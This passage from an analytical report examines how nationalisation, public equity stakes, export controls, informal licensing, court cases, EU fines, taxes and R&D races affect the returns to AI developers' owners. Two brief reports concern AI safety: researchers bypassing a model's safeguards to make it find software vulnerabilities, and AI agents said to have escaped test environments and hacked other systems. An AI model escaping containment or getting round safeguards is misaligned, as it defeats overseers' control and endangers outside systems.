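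The estimate for the United States reached 10% in 1974, but the country never nationalised its oil industry. This doesn't count much against the method, since something with a 10% chance of happening should fail to happen nine times out of ten. Mahdavi also found that nationalisation became more likely in the year or two after other countries had done it, perhaps because those countries had shown they could get away with it. If that applies to AI, one government's takeover of a developer would raise the risk for developers elsewhere.

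Governments sometimes seize oil fields when they could tax them more instead. In a summary for VoxEU, Guriev and co-authors explain that a government both signs the contract with the company and enforces it, so neither side can rely on the other's promises. In their formal model, the company can refuse to pay a tax, keep the current year's revenue and lose the field. When the oil price is very high, the company would rather do that than pay a large tax, so the government seizes the field, even though it will run it less efficiently than the company.

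That reasoning doesn't fit the United States very well. The tax authorities can collect a special levy from an American developer because it would find it hard to disappear with a year's revenue. If the government mainly wants money, a tax is probably more likely than the oil studies suggest, and a takeover less likely. Owners would lose part of the profit either way. A tax is less useful to a government that wants control for military reasons.

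### Whether a seized developer would keep its value

An oil field stays where it is, and a government can hire engineers to run it. Suppose a field will produce oil worth 100 a year for twenty years. A government that takes it gets 2,000, before discounting and running costs. Now suppose an AI model also earns 100 in its first year, but newer models cut its income by three-quarters every year after that. A government that took the model and never produced a successor would get about 133.

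Whether it could produce a successor depends largely on the staff. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, who did technical work at a leading developer for several years, argues that coercion would destroy much of what the government wanted. Developers have no reliable recipe for making the best model, so they depend on the judgement of a fairly small number of researchers. Many of these researchers are already rich, and some joined because they believed in the company's mission. Californian law lets them move freely to a competitor. Meta offered researchers tens of millions of dollars each but had still not caught up with the leading companies in early 2026.

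jhallard describes an invented case in which the government forces Anthropic to retrain Claude without some of its safety restrictions. The company obeys, but takes twice as long as usual. Three or four senior researchers leave within a month, which disrupts the teams that depended on them. Investors start to worry about political interference and the company finds it harder to raise money, although it still has to pay for the computing it has ordered. The government guarantees its loans in return for board seats, and the added security clearances and reporting slow the work further. By the end, the government controls a company that has fallen behind.

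No government has yet tested this on an AI developer, and some steps in the argument may be weaker than they look. Researchers might stay if they thought the country was in danger, as many scientists did during the Manhattan Project. Data centres are more like oil fields, because another developer can use seized chips fairly quickly. A government may also want the present model for a particular military purpose, or want to stop anyone else from using it. It would then not need the company to stay ahead and would accept the loss of commercial value.

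The prospect of such a loss makes a government that wants revenue less likely to act. If it acts anyway, the owners also lose money, unless a court awards them the earlier market price.

The protection also weakens as AI takes over more of the research. jhallard compares a developer that needs 200 irreplaceable researchers with one in which 15 executives oversee mostly automated research. The government can't force 200 people to work hard, but it has long influenced executives through contracts, investigations and appointments. The government might therefore do best to wait until the staff matter less. jhallard leaves open how far automation will go, and thinks the last 50 people might keep their influence indefinitely.

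In the numerical example above, the owners could keep 450 when the government could not run the project, but only 180 when it could run it fairly well. Automated research would move a developer towards the lower figure. It would probably also make the company much more profitable, so the owners would lose their protection at about the time their profits rose. Anthropic's November statement to investors suggests that this may not be far off. Chips and electricity would still be expensive, and a government that relied on private investors to pay for them would have some reason to hold back.

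### The proposals of 2026

A company can try to avoid a takeover by giving the government part of the profit in advance. In early June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the government take a 50% stake in AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. On June 5 President Trump confirmed that his administration was also considering public stakes, in which "the American public essentially becomes a partner with the companies". Asked about Sanders's plan, Trump said that on economics the two had "certain things that aren't that far apart". Deutscher (2026) reports both proposals in *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*.

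White House officials had talked with Sam Altman for more than a year about OpenAI donating shares to an investment fund, according to reports that Deutscher collects. The fund might pay dividends to American households. OpenAI had suggested a similar "Public Wealth Fund" in a policy paper in April. In July Altman was suggesting that each leading AI company give 5% of its equity to US sovereign funds, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026).

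Anthropic's position is harder to establish. Dario Amodei held talks at the White House in April, but it is unclear whether the talks included a stake. Trump said in June that he would probably meet "all the big" developers the following week. As of early December, none of them appears to have handed over any shares.

At Anthropic's November offering price, a 5% stake would be worth $75 billion, or just under $600 per American household. Households would receive only the dividends, and a company that spends all its revenue on computing is unlikely to pay any for some time. Sanders's 50% would be worth $750 billion.

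A donation of shares also differs from the deals the administration has made elsewhere. In May the Commerce Department agreed to give $2.013 billion in grants to nine companies involved in quantum computing, including IBM, in return for shares. The chipmaker GlobalFoundries was reportedly giving up about 1%. If the government pays a fair price for new shares, the existing owners lose nothing, because their smaller stake is in a company with more cash. Giving shares away does cost them money, so it makes sense for them only if they get something else in return.

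### When a donated stake pays for itself

Let *s* be the share of the company that the owners give away. Let *p* be the probability of a takeover without the deal, *q* the probability with it, and *k* the recovery fraction. Without a deal, the owners can expect to keep 1 − *p*(1 − *k*) of the undisturbed value. With a deal, they own only 1 − *s* of the company but face the lower risk. The stake pays if

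(1 − *s*)(1 − *q*(1 − *k*)) > 1 − *p*(1 − *k*).

Suppose that giving the state a 5% stake reduces the chance of a takeover from 10% to 2%. If a takeover would leave the owners with nothing, they can expect to keep 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.931 of the company's value with the deal and 0.900 without it, so they should accept. If they would recover half the value of their shares in a takeover, the figures are 0.9405 with the deal and 0.950 without it, so they should refuse.

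| Recovery fraction | Value kept without a stake | Value kept with a 5% stake | Largest stake worth giving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.931 | 8.2% |
| 0.25 | 0.925 | 0.936 | 6.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.950 | 0.941 | 4.0% |
| 0.75 | 0.975 | 0.945 | 2.0% |

The owners break even when they expect to recover about 38%. A company that trusts the courts to award the market price should therefore offer very little, while one that fears gradual control without compensation has more reason to make a deal. A stake is not worth giving if it is larger than *p*(1 − *k*), the expected loss it is meant to prevent. Owners would benefit from voluntarily giving up Sanders's 50% only if they expected to lose more than half the company's value without the deal.

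The weak point is the assumed fall from 10% to 2%. The federal government already takes 21% of corporate profits in tax. If it also owned 5% of what is left, its share of each extra dollar of profit would rise from 21 cents to about 25 cents. A government that was otherwise ready to take the whole company probably wouldn't be dissuaded by another four cents, especially if it wanted control of the system for military reasons. A stake might have more effect on voters. If people held shares in AI companies through a public fund, some might object to a policy that reduced the value of those shares, though others might conclude that 5% was too small.

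Experience with oil contracts suggests that sharing revenue doesn't end the risk. The economists Stroebel and van Benthem studied 2,468 extraction agreements between companies and 38 countries. They show that when a company doesn't know how much the government would lose from a seizure, even the best possible contract will sometimes end in seizure. A company that gave every government enough to rule out seizure would overpay the many that would never have seized anything.

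Stroebel and van Benthem also found that under most real contracts the payments rise roughly in line with the oil price, which helps to explain why seizures happen. A fixed 5% public shareholding has a similar limitation, because if the company becomes ten times as valuable, so does the 95% that the government could still take. A government might have less reason to break an agreement that gave the public 2% of profits at today's level and 20% of any profits above a very high level. Owners would pay the larger share only if the system succeeded, when the threat of a takeover is probably greatest.

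The obsolescing bargain applies to the stake as well. Once a company has donated 5%, the shares are gone, and a later president who wants 10% can simply ask. Thomas and Worrall's result about delayed payments suggests a remedy, which is to transfer the shares gradually, say half a percentage point a year for ten years, and stop if the government takes control. It would then always have something to lose. (A government that had seized the whole company would not miss the last few instalments, so this can deter smaller demands more easily than a full takeover.)

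The effect of a public stake also depends on whether the shares carry votes. Non-voting shares would give the public a financial return but no control. With voting shares, the government could influence decisions from inside, which might raise the chance of a soft nationalisation.

If the public is angry at the whole industry, a donation by OpenAI alone might lower the risk for its competitors, which would have given up nothing. Each company therefore has a reason to wait for another to go first. Altman's plan deals with this by having all the leading companies give up the same share.

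### Support that raises returns

So far the only benefit to the owners has been a lower risk of takeover, but a government can also make a developer more profitable. If the deal increases the company's undisturbed value by a fraction *g*, the left side of the condition is multiplied by 1 + *g*. In the case where owners recover half after a takeover, they would accept a 5% stake if *g* were just over 1%, so a fairly small favour from the government could be enough to secure their agreement.

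The simplest way for a government to help Anthropic is to buy from it. A ten-year contract or payment in advance would provide the steady income that Anthropic's other customers don't promise. But Anthropic's computing bills are so large that the government would have to buy an enormous amount to make much difference, and a customer that big would have a strong say over prices and what the company builds next.

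A loan guarantee is a promise by the government to repay lenders if the company cannot, which lets the company borrow at a lower rate. Reducing the interest on $100 billion of debt from 8% to 5% would save $3 billion a year. If that saving continued indefinitely, it would be worth $30 billion at a discount rate of 10%. That alone would not justify giving away $75 billion in shares, but the guarantee would be worth much more in a crisis, when private lenders might refuse to lend at all. Owners would do best to arrange it while the company is healthy, because the terms are much worse once a company is running out of cash, as AIG's shareholders found.

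jhallard doubts that money from the government would do much for a developer's technical position. Cash is easy to provide, but good researchers and fast work are scarcer, and the audits and classified projects that come with public money could slow a company down.

The most valuable support might be protection from rivals. Officials could give one developer first place in the queue for chips, speed up its permits for power stations, or grant visas to its researchers sooner than to a competitor's. If that extended its lead from one year to two, it could charge high prices for twice as long. But jhallard expects a protected company to improve more slowly, because competition is part of why developers work so fast, and thinks a foreign rival could then catch up.

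A developer whose profits depend on such favours is also easier to control, because the government could threaten to withdraw the chips or the permits instead of seizing anything or going to court. The same support would leave the companies that the government didn't choose with higher costs and fewer customers, even without a threat of nationalisation.

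## How licences, export controls and other restrictions reduce revenue

Even without nationalising a developer, a government can cut its profits by deciding when the developer may release a model, who may use it and for what. The US government did this to Anthropic and OpenAI in June 2026, and the European Union gained similar powers in August.

### Where a restriction enters a profit forecast

The developer in the earlier example has revenue of 100 a year, fixed computing bills of 70, other costs of 10 and a profit of 20. The table shows its profit under seven restrictions, assuming that costs stay the same unless the restriction adds to them.

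| Restriction | Line of the forecast that changes | Profit (20 without it) |
|---|---|---|
| Release one month late | Time on sale: revenue falls to 91.7 | 11.7 |
| Ban on sales to countries that supply a tenth of revenue | Number of customers: revenue falls to 90 | 10 |
| Ban on a use that brings in 5% of revenue | Usage per customer: revenue falls to 95 | 15 |
| Testing and record-keeping that cost 2 a year | Operating costs: rise to 82 | 18 |
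| Fine of 3% of revenue | One-off charge of 3 | 17, in one year only |
| Special tax of 3% of revenue | Tax: 3 every year | 17 |
| Special tax of 10% of profit | Tax: 2 every year | 18 |

Restrictions do the most damage through lost sales, because a developer still has to pay for its computing. It could use the idle chips for research or rent them to another company, but a supplier can't always find another use for what it has bought. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence for sales to China of the H20, an AI chip Nvidia had designed for that market. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and purchase commitments it no longer needed, and lost a further $2.5 billion of sales in the same quarter.

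### What a delay costs

Suppose a developer has a lead of 120 days and earns the same amount on each of them. An order takes its model off the market for 19 days while its rivals carry on working. The rivals catch up on the same date as before, so the developer has only 101 days of lead left and has lost 19/120, or about 16%, of the lead's profit. (That is before fixed bills. If the lead would have brought in 100 against fixed costs of 80, the owners' profit falls from 20 to about 4.)

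If every new model has to wait 19 days for a review, whoever makes it, the rival's model is late too, so the lead starts later but still lasts 120 days. At a discount rate of 10%, receiving the same profit 19 days later reduces its value by about 0.5%. A developer whose rivals escape the delay loses roughly thirty times as much.

This only works if each model has its own waiting period. If a government instead freezes all releases for a fixed period, such as the month of June, a rival whose model won't be ready until October loses nothing. The freeze can therefore cost the leader the full 16%, even though it applies to every developer.

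Customers also take time to adopt a new model, so the later days of a lead are probably worth more than the early ones. If sales start at zero and rise steadily, the first 19 days bring in only 2.5% of the lead's total revenue. A halt during those days costs the developer no more than that if sales then resume at the level they would have reached without it. If the halt instead delays adoption by 19 days, the developer loses the revenue from the last 19 days of its lead, when sales are highest, which is 29% of the total.

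### The June 2026 export controls

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small number of trusted organisations for defending their software. On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company disabled both models for everyone, including customers the order did not cover. It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

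The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes tests in which several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, including one from OpenAI and one from the Chinese company Moonshot. Dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the ability a normal feature of any model that writes secure code. Amazon had about $8 billion invested in Anthropic, but it also sells rival models (Roytburg, *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*, 2026). Nobody has shown that Amazon meant to hurt a competitor, but a rival that finds a flaw may be able to start a process that takes the leading model off the market.

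On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). On June 30 it lifted the controls, and Fable returned on July 1, 19 days after the order. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after the company agreed to a set of security commitments. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at the time, and Semafor noted that this added to the pressure to settle.

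Some costs continued after the halt ended. Anthropic promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models, staff to work alongside them and a "significant compute allocation" for their research. It also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Fable sends blocked requests to an older, cheaper model, so each harmless request blocked by mistake slightly reduces revenue and annoys the customer.

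The direct loss of sales was probably modest, because every other Claude model stayed available, though *Redeploying Fable 5* gives no figure for it. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) compared forecasts from before and after the ban, and its central estimate of Anthropic's annualised revenue in May 2027 stayed at $93 billion. The estimated chance of a very bad outcome rose, but most of that increase disappeared after the controls ended. These are one forecaster's judgements, not measured losses.

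Selling an older model can reduce the loss of revenue. FutureSearch gives prices of $50 per million tokens of output for Fable (a token is a fragment of a word) and $25 for the next model down. If customers kept working at the same rate on the cheaper model, Anthropic would have lost half the revenue from them instead of all of it. In the example with the 120-day lead, that reduces the loss of revenue from 16% to about 8%. A company with only one model to sell could not limit its losses this way.

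Customers may also change their plans permanently. David Linthicum, a cloud analyst whom Roytburg interviewed, expected some foreign buyers to gradually move to suppliers in their own countries, though he thought only China had a serious alternative. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that an American company could break export rules if its internal tools pass a foreign employee's request to a controlled model. A customer that has to guard against this will pay less for the model or choose one that is not subject to export controls.

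Some American firms that sell to China have reacted similarly. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani and colleagues, 2024) studied American suppliers whose Chinese customers came under US export controls. The suppliers became more likely to drop other Chinese customers, including ones the controls didn't cover, and together they lost about $130 billion in stock market value. Their profitability and employment also fell. Those controls lasted for years, so the figures are weak evidence about a 19-day halt, but they suggest that a lasting control on AI models would cost more than the sales it forbids.

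### A licensing system that nobody enacted

Ten days before the order against Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) explains that it directed a group led by the National Security Agency to design an early-access framework, under which officials can examine a new model for up to thirty days before its launch. Taking part is voluntary, and one clause rules out reading the order as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security, a legal-analysis site, argues that the president would in any case have needed an existing statute or a new law from Congress to create such a requirement lawfully.

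OpenAI planned to open its GPT-5.6 models to everyone on June 26, but the government asked it to begin with a small group of partners. OpenAI complied and told officials who the partners were. It objected to this kind of access process becoming the "long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration cleared a broad launch on July 8. The 12-day delay was a tenth of a 120-day lead, and OpenAI had some paying customers in the meantime, so its loss was presumably smaller than Anthropic's.

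Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for Lawfare, and sets out the reasoning more fully in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, for the Center for American Progress. Two weeks after removing one company's best models from the market, the government made a request to that company's main competitor, which could hardly treat it as optional. Officials then approved the full launch, as a licensing authority would, although no single step amounted to a licence.

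Two cases in one month don't prove that a permanent system exists, and Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. But the informality is itself a problem for owners, because a licensing statute would normally set criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August and declined to publish it, so outsiders don't know which models it covers, and a company that hasn't seen it can't estimate its chance of failing the test.

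Axios' *AI+ Government* newsletter describes the White House's approach to AI as case-by-case intervention without clear rules. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that some people in the industry even wanted to return to the Biden administration's style of regulation.

How much the thirty days set a developer back depends on what it would have done with them. A company that already tests its own models for a month before release can give officials access during that month without delaying the release. For a company that would otherwise release immediately, the wait uses up a quarter of a 120-day lead, unless its rivals wait too. Some rivals don't have to, because the framework leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) names Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's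 Qwen among the advanced Chinese models that the framework was never likely to reach.

### The supply-chain designation and the courts

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military uses of Claude also led to a restriction that affected the company through its customers. In February, President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). On March 4 the company received a letter designating it a supply-chain risk, under rules Congress wrote mainly to guard against sabotage by foreign adversaries.

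Two courts could reach opposite results because the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws, a distinction Anthropic (2026) draws in its appeal brief. One designation rested on a defence procurement statute, and Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, suspended it on March 26. The other rested on a law about the security of federal purchasing, and challenges to it go to the appeals court in Washington. On April 8 that court refused to pause the second designation, although it thought Anthropic likely to "suffer some irreparable harm" during the case, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).

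On August 27 Judge Lin ruled the first designation unlawful and found that it violated Anthropic's constitutional rights. The Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after the designation, which she said was not "consistent with a genuine fear that Anthropic is a saboteur", as quoted in Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). A week later the government told the appeals court that this ruling didn't settle the other case. It argued that the two designations were separate actions, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026).

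The appeals court upheld the second designation on September 25, two to one. The majority accepted that Claude's built-in limits and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, did not think the law covered a supplier that openly enforces its own restrictions. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects it to agree, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

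In March Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, told the court that the government's actions could reduce 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales, harm reputation* puts the possible loss from Pentagon work alone at hundreds of millions. The larger figure includes commercial customers who might read the ban as broadly as possible and stop using Claude altogether.

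Many companies seem to have read the designation narrowly. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, told customers that it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. Fortune's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that Microsoft's lawyers agreed the company could keep working with Anthropic on other projects, and that Lockheed Martin expected "minimal impacts". Anthropic then earned $17 billion in the third quarter. It might have earned more without the dispute, and the March ruling had blocked part of the threat, but there is no sign of customers leaving in large numbers.

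Anthropic did lose business from the Pentagon itself. By June the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Claude, according to Roytburg. A later court victory would remove the label but would not bring those contracts back.

### Why owners are seldom paid

A company that defeats a federal order in court usually gets the order cancelled but no compensation for lost sales. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the main law for challenging federal agencies, allows suits for relief "other than money damages". Export controls are even harder to challenge because Congress has exempted most decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from APA review.

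A company can also claim that a restriction is so severe that it amounts to a taking of property. Courts judge most such claims by a test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). A railway company wanted to build an office tower of more than 50 storeys on top of Grand Central Terminal and would have received at least $3 million a year in rent from it. The city refused because the station was a protected landmark. The Supreme Court held that the city owed nothing, since the company could still run the station and earn a reasonable return.

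Under *Penn Central*, a court weighs how much the owner has lost, whether the rule upset expectations that investors had reasonably relied on, and what kind of action the government took. A physical invasion of the property greatly strengthens the owner's claim, while a general rule for the public good weakens it.

An AI developer would struggle with the first factor, because courts compare the loss with the value of the whole property and have tolerated very large losses. In *Hadacheck v. Sebastian* (1915), a Los Angeles ordinance cut the value of a brickyard from $800,000 to $60,000, a fall of 92.5%, and the owner received no compensation. Temporary bans are particularly hard to challenge. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Supreme Court refused to treat a ban on building near Lake Tahoe as automatically a taking, even though it lasted 32 months, far longer than 19 days without a developer's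 newest model.

Investors' expectations don't help a claim for compensation much either. Export controls on technology are decades old, and a prospectus that warns of government action makes it harder to argue that the action came as a surprise. In *Mitchell Arms v. United States* (1993), the government had revoked permits to import assault rifles after the importer had made contracts to buy them. A federal appeals court found that the chance to sell the rifles in the United States was not a property right, because it had always depended on the government's permission. A court might take the same view of the chance to sell a model abroad if the sale needs an export licence.

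A developer would have its best chance on the third factor if the government had singled it out. Judge Lin's finding of retaliation could support that argument, but few restrictions will come with such evidence. Owners are in a stronger position when the government has made them a promise. To encourage healthy savings banks to take over failing ones, regulators had promised them favourable accounting treatment, which Congress then abolished. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held the government liable for breach of contract. A developer that signs a supply or guarantee deal with the government could ask for a similar promise about future restrictions.

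In most cases the recovery fraction after a restriction is therefore simply what the restricted business is still worth, with no payment on top.

### Europe's power to fine and to withdraw

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. The Commission can demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model and require a developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or order its withdrawal. It can fine a developer that breaches the rules up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

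The maximum fine of 3% of annual revenue equals about eleven days' sales, or roughly $2 billion at the pace of Anthropic's third quarter. Exclusion from the market could cost far more. A developer that earned a fifth of its revenue in the EU would lose more than the maximum fine after 55 days out of the market. Some companies keep products out of Europe without being ordered to. In 2024 Meta withheld AI models that could handle images, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment.

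Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission was planning to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December 2026. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. A formal investigation can last a long time and end without a penalty. The Commission may also lack authority over this conduct. The Act exempts some research and testing done before a product reaches the market, and some lawyers think the exemption applies here.

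### Taxes on AI revenue and AI profit

Governments can also take part of the proceeds without restricting sales. In May 2025 Dario Amodei suggested a tax of perhaps 3% on AI companies' revenue from each use of a model, with the government redistributing the money. In the third quarter of 2026, a 3% tax would have cost Anthropic about $510 million and nearly doubled its operating loss, while a tax on profit would have collected nothing from the company.

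In August 2025, Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales to China in return for export licences, which is in effect a tax. Such payments can be worthwhile for owners if the alternative is no sales, but a government that profits from licences has a reason to require more of them.

A profit tax is gentler only if it also gives relief for losses. Suppose a project costs 90 and has an even chance of bringing in 200 or nothing, so the expected return is 100. A 30% tax on profit takes 33 if the project succeeds. Without relief for the loss if it fails, the expected return after tax is 83.5, which is less than the project costs. If the government refunds 30% of the loss, the expected return is 97 and the project is still worth starting. A windfall tax on whichever developer wins, with no relief for those that lose, would therefore discourage more investment than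 its rate suggests.

### Rules that protect the owners

Restrictions can also raise a developer's profit, most obviously by burdening its competitors more. Compliance work costing $500 million a year would take less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter pace, but a quarter of the revenue of a company with $2 billion in annual sales. The smaller company might give up or sell itself to a larger one.

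Anthropic has asked for regulation that applies equally to all the leading developers. It has also said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. It gives safety as its reason, but equal treatment also serves its commercial interest, because a delay would cost it far less if its competitors were delayed too.

Approval may also bring in customers, since a hospital or bank might buy only a model that has passed a recognised test. For the developer in the table, testing that costs 2 a year pays for itself if it raises revenue by 2% and the extra customers cost little to serve.

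Rules can also prevent accidents that would lead to harsher restrictions. In October 2023 a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, struck a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had already hit, and dragged her along the road. California suspended Cruise's permits, partly because regulators believed the company had withheld information. General Motors stopped funding the business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it. Cruise's main rival, Waymo, kept its permits and continued to expand.

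Suppose a safety rule costs owners 2% of the company's value and reduces the chance of a disaster from 10% to 5%, and a disaster would destroy 60% of that value. The rule saves them an expected 3% (0.05 × 60%), so they should want it. But it is hard to know whether a rule would halve the chance, and a poor one could cost the same 2% and prevent nothing.

The best measurements of how a broad technology rule affects investors come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law in force since May 2018. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018), in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, compared young technology companies in the EU with similar ones in the United States. After the law took effect, the number of weekly deals in the EU fell by 17.6% relative to the American group, and the average deal shrank by 39.6%. Janssen and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and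 the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared and the number of new ones fell by half.

Large companies did better than small ones under the EU's privacy law, the GDPR. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg studied the outside suppliers that more than 27,000 websites used for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. In the week after the law took effect, websites cut their use of these suppliers by 15% for visitors from the EU. They tended to drop small suppliers, so the market became 17% more concentrated, and Google and Facebook gained share. Most of the effect had faded by the end of 2018, though it lasted longer in advertising.

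The sizes of these effects probably don't carry over to AI developers. The privacy law covered almost any business that held personal data, whereas the AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models fall on a few very large companies. The venture study also covers only a few months, and some American companies in its comparison group had to obey the privacy law too. The advantage for large companies seems more likely to apply to AI developers, because it comes from spreading a fixed cost over more sales. But a developer like Anthropic could lose part of that benefit, because many of the young companies that would lose funding under a broad AI rule are its customers and pay by use.

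## What happens to returns when a competitor arrives first

Since the 1970s, economists have studied how rivals reduce a firm's expected profit, mostly in races for patents.

### A race for a single prize

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, imagined *n* identical firms trying to make the same discovery. Each has the same chance per year, *h*, of succeeding. The first to succeed takes a prize *V* and the others get nothing. Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation*, kept this race but changed the way firms pay for their research. With a discount rate *r*, one firm's expected prize before costs is

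*hV* / (*r* + *nh*).

Suppose *h* is 0.25 and *r* is 0.10. A firm working alone waits four years for success on average, and its prospect is worth 0.25/0.35, or 71% of *V*. Discounting over the wait accounts for the other 29%. With four firms, the first success comes after about a year on average, so the race is worth more in total, 91% of *V*. But each firm has only a one-in-four chance of winning, so its prospect is worth 23% of *V*, about two thirds less than if it worked alone.

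Loury's firms pay for all their research at the start. In Lee and Wilde's version, they also pay a yearly amount until somebody wins. Whether rivals make each firm spend more or less depends on this difference. Suppose research costs each firm 10% of *V* a year. A lone firm expects to spend 29% of *V* in total and make a profit of 43%. One of four firms expects to spend 9%, because the race ends sooner, and make a profit of 14%. If it had committed the full 29% in advance, it would expect to lose 6%.

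AI developers are between the two. A developer can cancel a training run when a rival wins but may still have to pay for computing it no longer needs, as Anthropic would.

### Where AI departs from the model

In this race a firm's chance of success is the same every year, however much work it has already done. This describes AI poorly, because each model builds on the data, code and experience behind the last one. *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation* (Doraszelski, 2003) gives each firm a stock of knowledge that raises its chance of success and fades as staff leave. In that version, the firm that is behind eventually works harder than the leader, because the leader can rely more on what it already knows.

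Some other models predict that the follower gives up. In an extreme case from *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, an arbitrarily small head start keeps the second firm out if both firms would lose money by racing all the way to a discovery. Doraszelski thinks catching up is closer to what happens in practice, and cites the race to sequence the human genome. When Celera, a private company, challenged the public project in 1998, the public project moved its target date from 2005 to 2003. Celera had started behind but still finished a draft first, in 2000.

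AI developers have mostly kept competing too. In *Who Will Make Money on AI?*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Gertz and Kilcrease (2026) name OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as the leaders, with Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek still in contention behind them.

A developer that finishes second can still sell its model, so the assumption that losers get nothing also fails. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives the second developer a share *S* of the market, though it predicts that *S* will be close to zero for artificial general intelligence. With two equal firms, *S* doesn't change either firm's expected payoff at the start, because a firm gives up *S* if it wins and gains *S* if it loses. At the rates above, that payoff is 42% of *V* whatever the value of *S*, though sharing the market makes it less risky.

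That holds as long as two developers together earn as much as one would have earned alone, which is unlikely if they compete on price. *Power Couple?* (2026), a study of AI growth and energy investment, finds that competition can reduce the return on a better model because the developers divide the customers and because revenue may grow more slowly as both models improve. A rival therefore affects the size of *V* as well as the chance of winning it.

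### A lead that ends

A more realistic prize is a period of high profit that ends when rivals match the system. Suppose a developer earns 100 a year while it has a lead and 10 a year afterwards. At a discount rate of 10%, a permanent income of 100 is worth 1,000 and a permanent income of 10 is worth 100. If the lead lasts *L* years and *d* is today's value of 1 due in *L* years, the winner has

1,000 × (1 − *d*) + 100 × *d*.

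The table applies this to the race between four equal firms. The three losers also earn 10 a year each once they match the winner. The last column gives what a firm can expect at the start of the race, before costs.

| Length of lead | Value to the winner | Value to each later firm | Expected value at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 91 |
| 3 months | 121 | 98 | 94 |
| 1 year | 182 | 91 | 103 |
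| 5 years | 441 | 62 | 143 |
| 10 years | 653 | 39 | 175 |
| Permanent | 1,000 | 0 | 227 |

With a three-month lead, the winner earns only about a quarter more than each firm it beat. Most of the loss in that row comes from rivals catching up quickly, and finishing second adds little. Suppose investors paid for a five-year lead. If their developer wins but keeps its lead for only three months, the recovery fraction is 121/441, or 27%. If it finishes three months behind a rival, the fraction is 22%.

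These results depend heavily on annual profit falling from 100 to 10. If customers were loyal enough that the developer still earned 50 a year after rivals caught up, a three-month lead would be worth 512. The profit the developer keeps after rivals catch up therefore matters more than a few extra months of lead.

A developer can also renew its lead with each new model. If it stays three months ahead, it always has the best model on sale and can keep earning 100 a year. If four developers take turns in the lead, each earns an average of 32.5 a year, worth 325. These earnings are before research costs, which for Anthropic are several times the cost of serving customers.

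### Why the first developer might stay ahead

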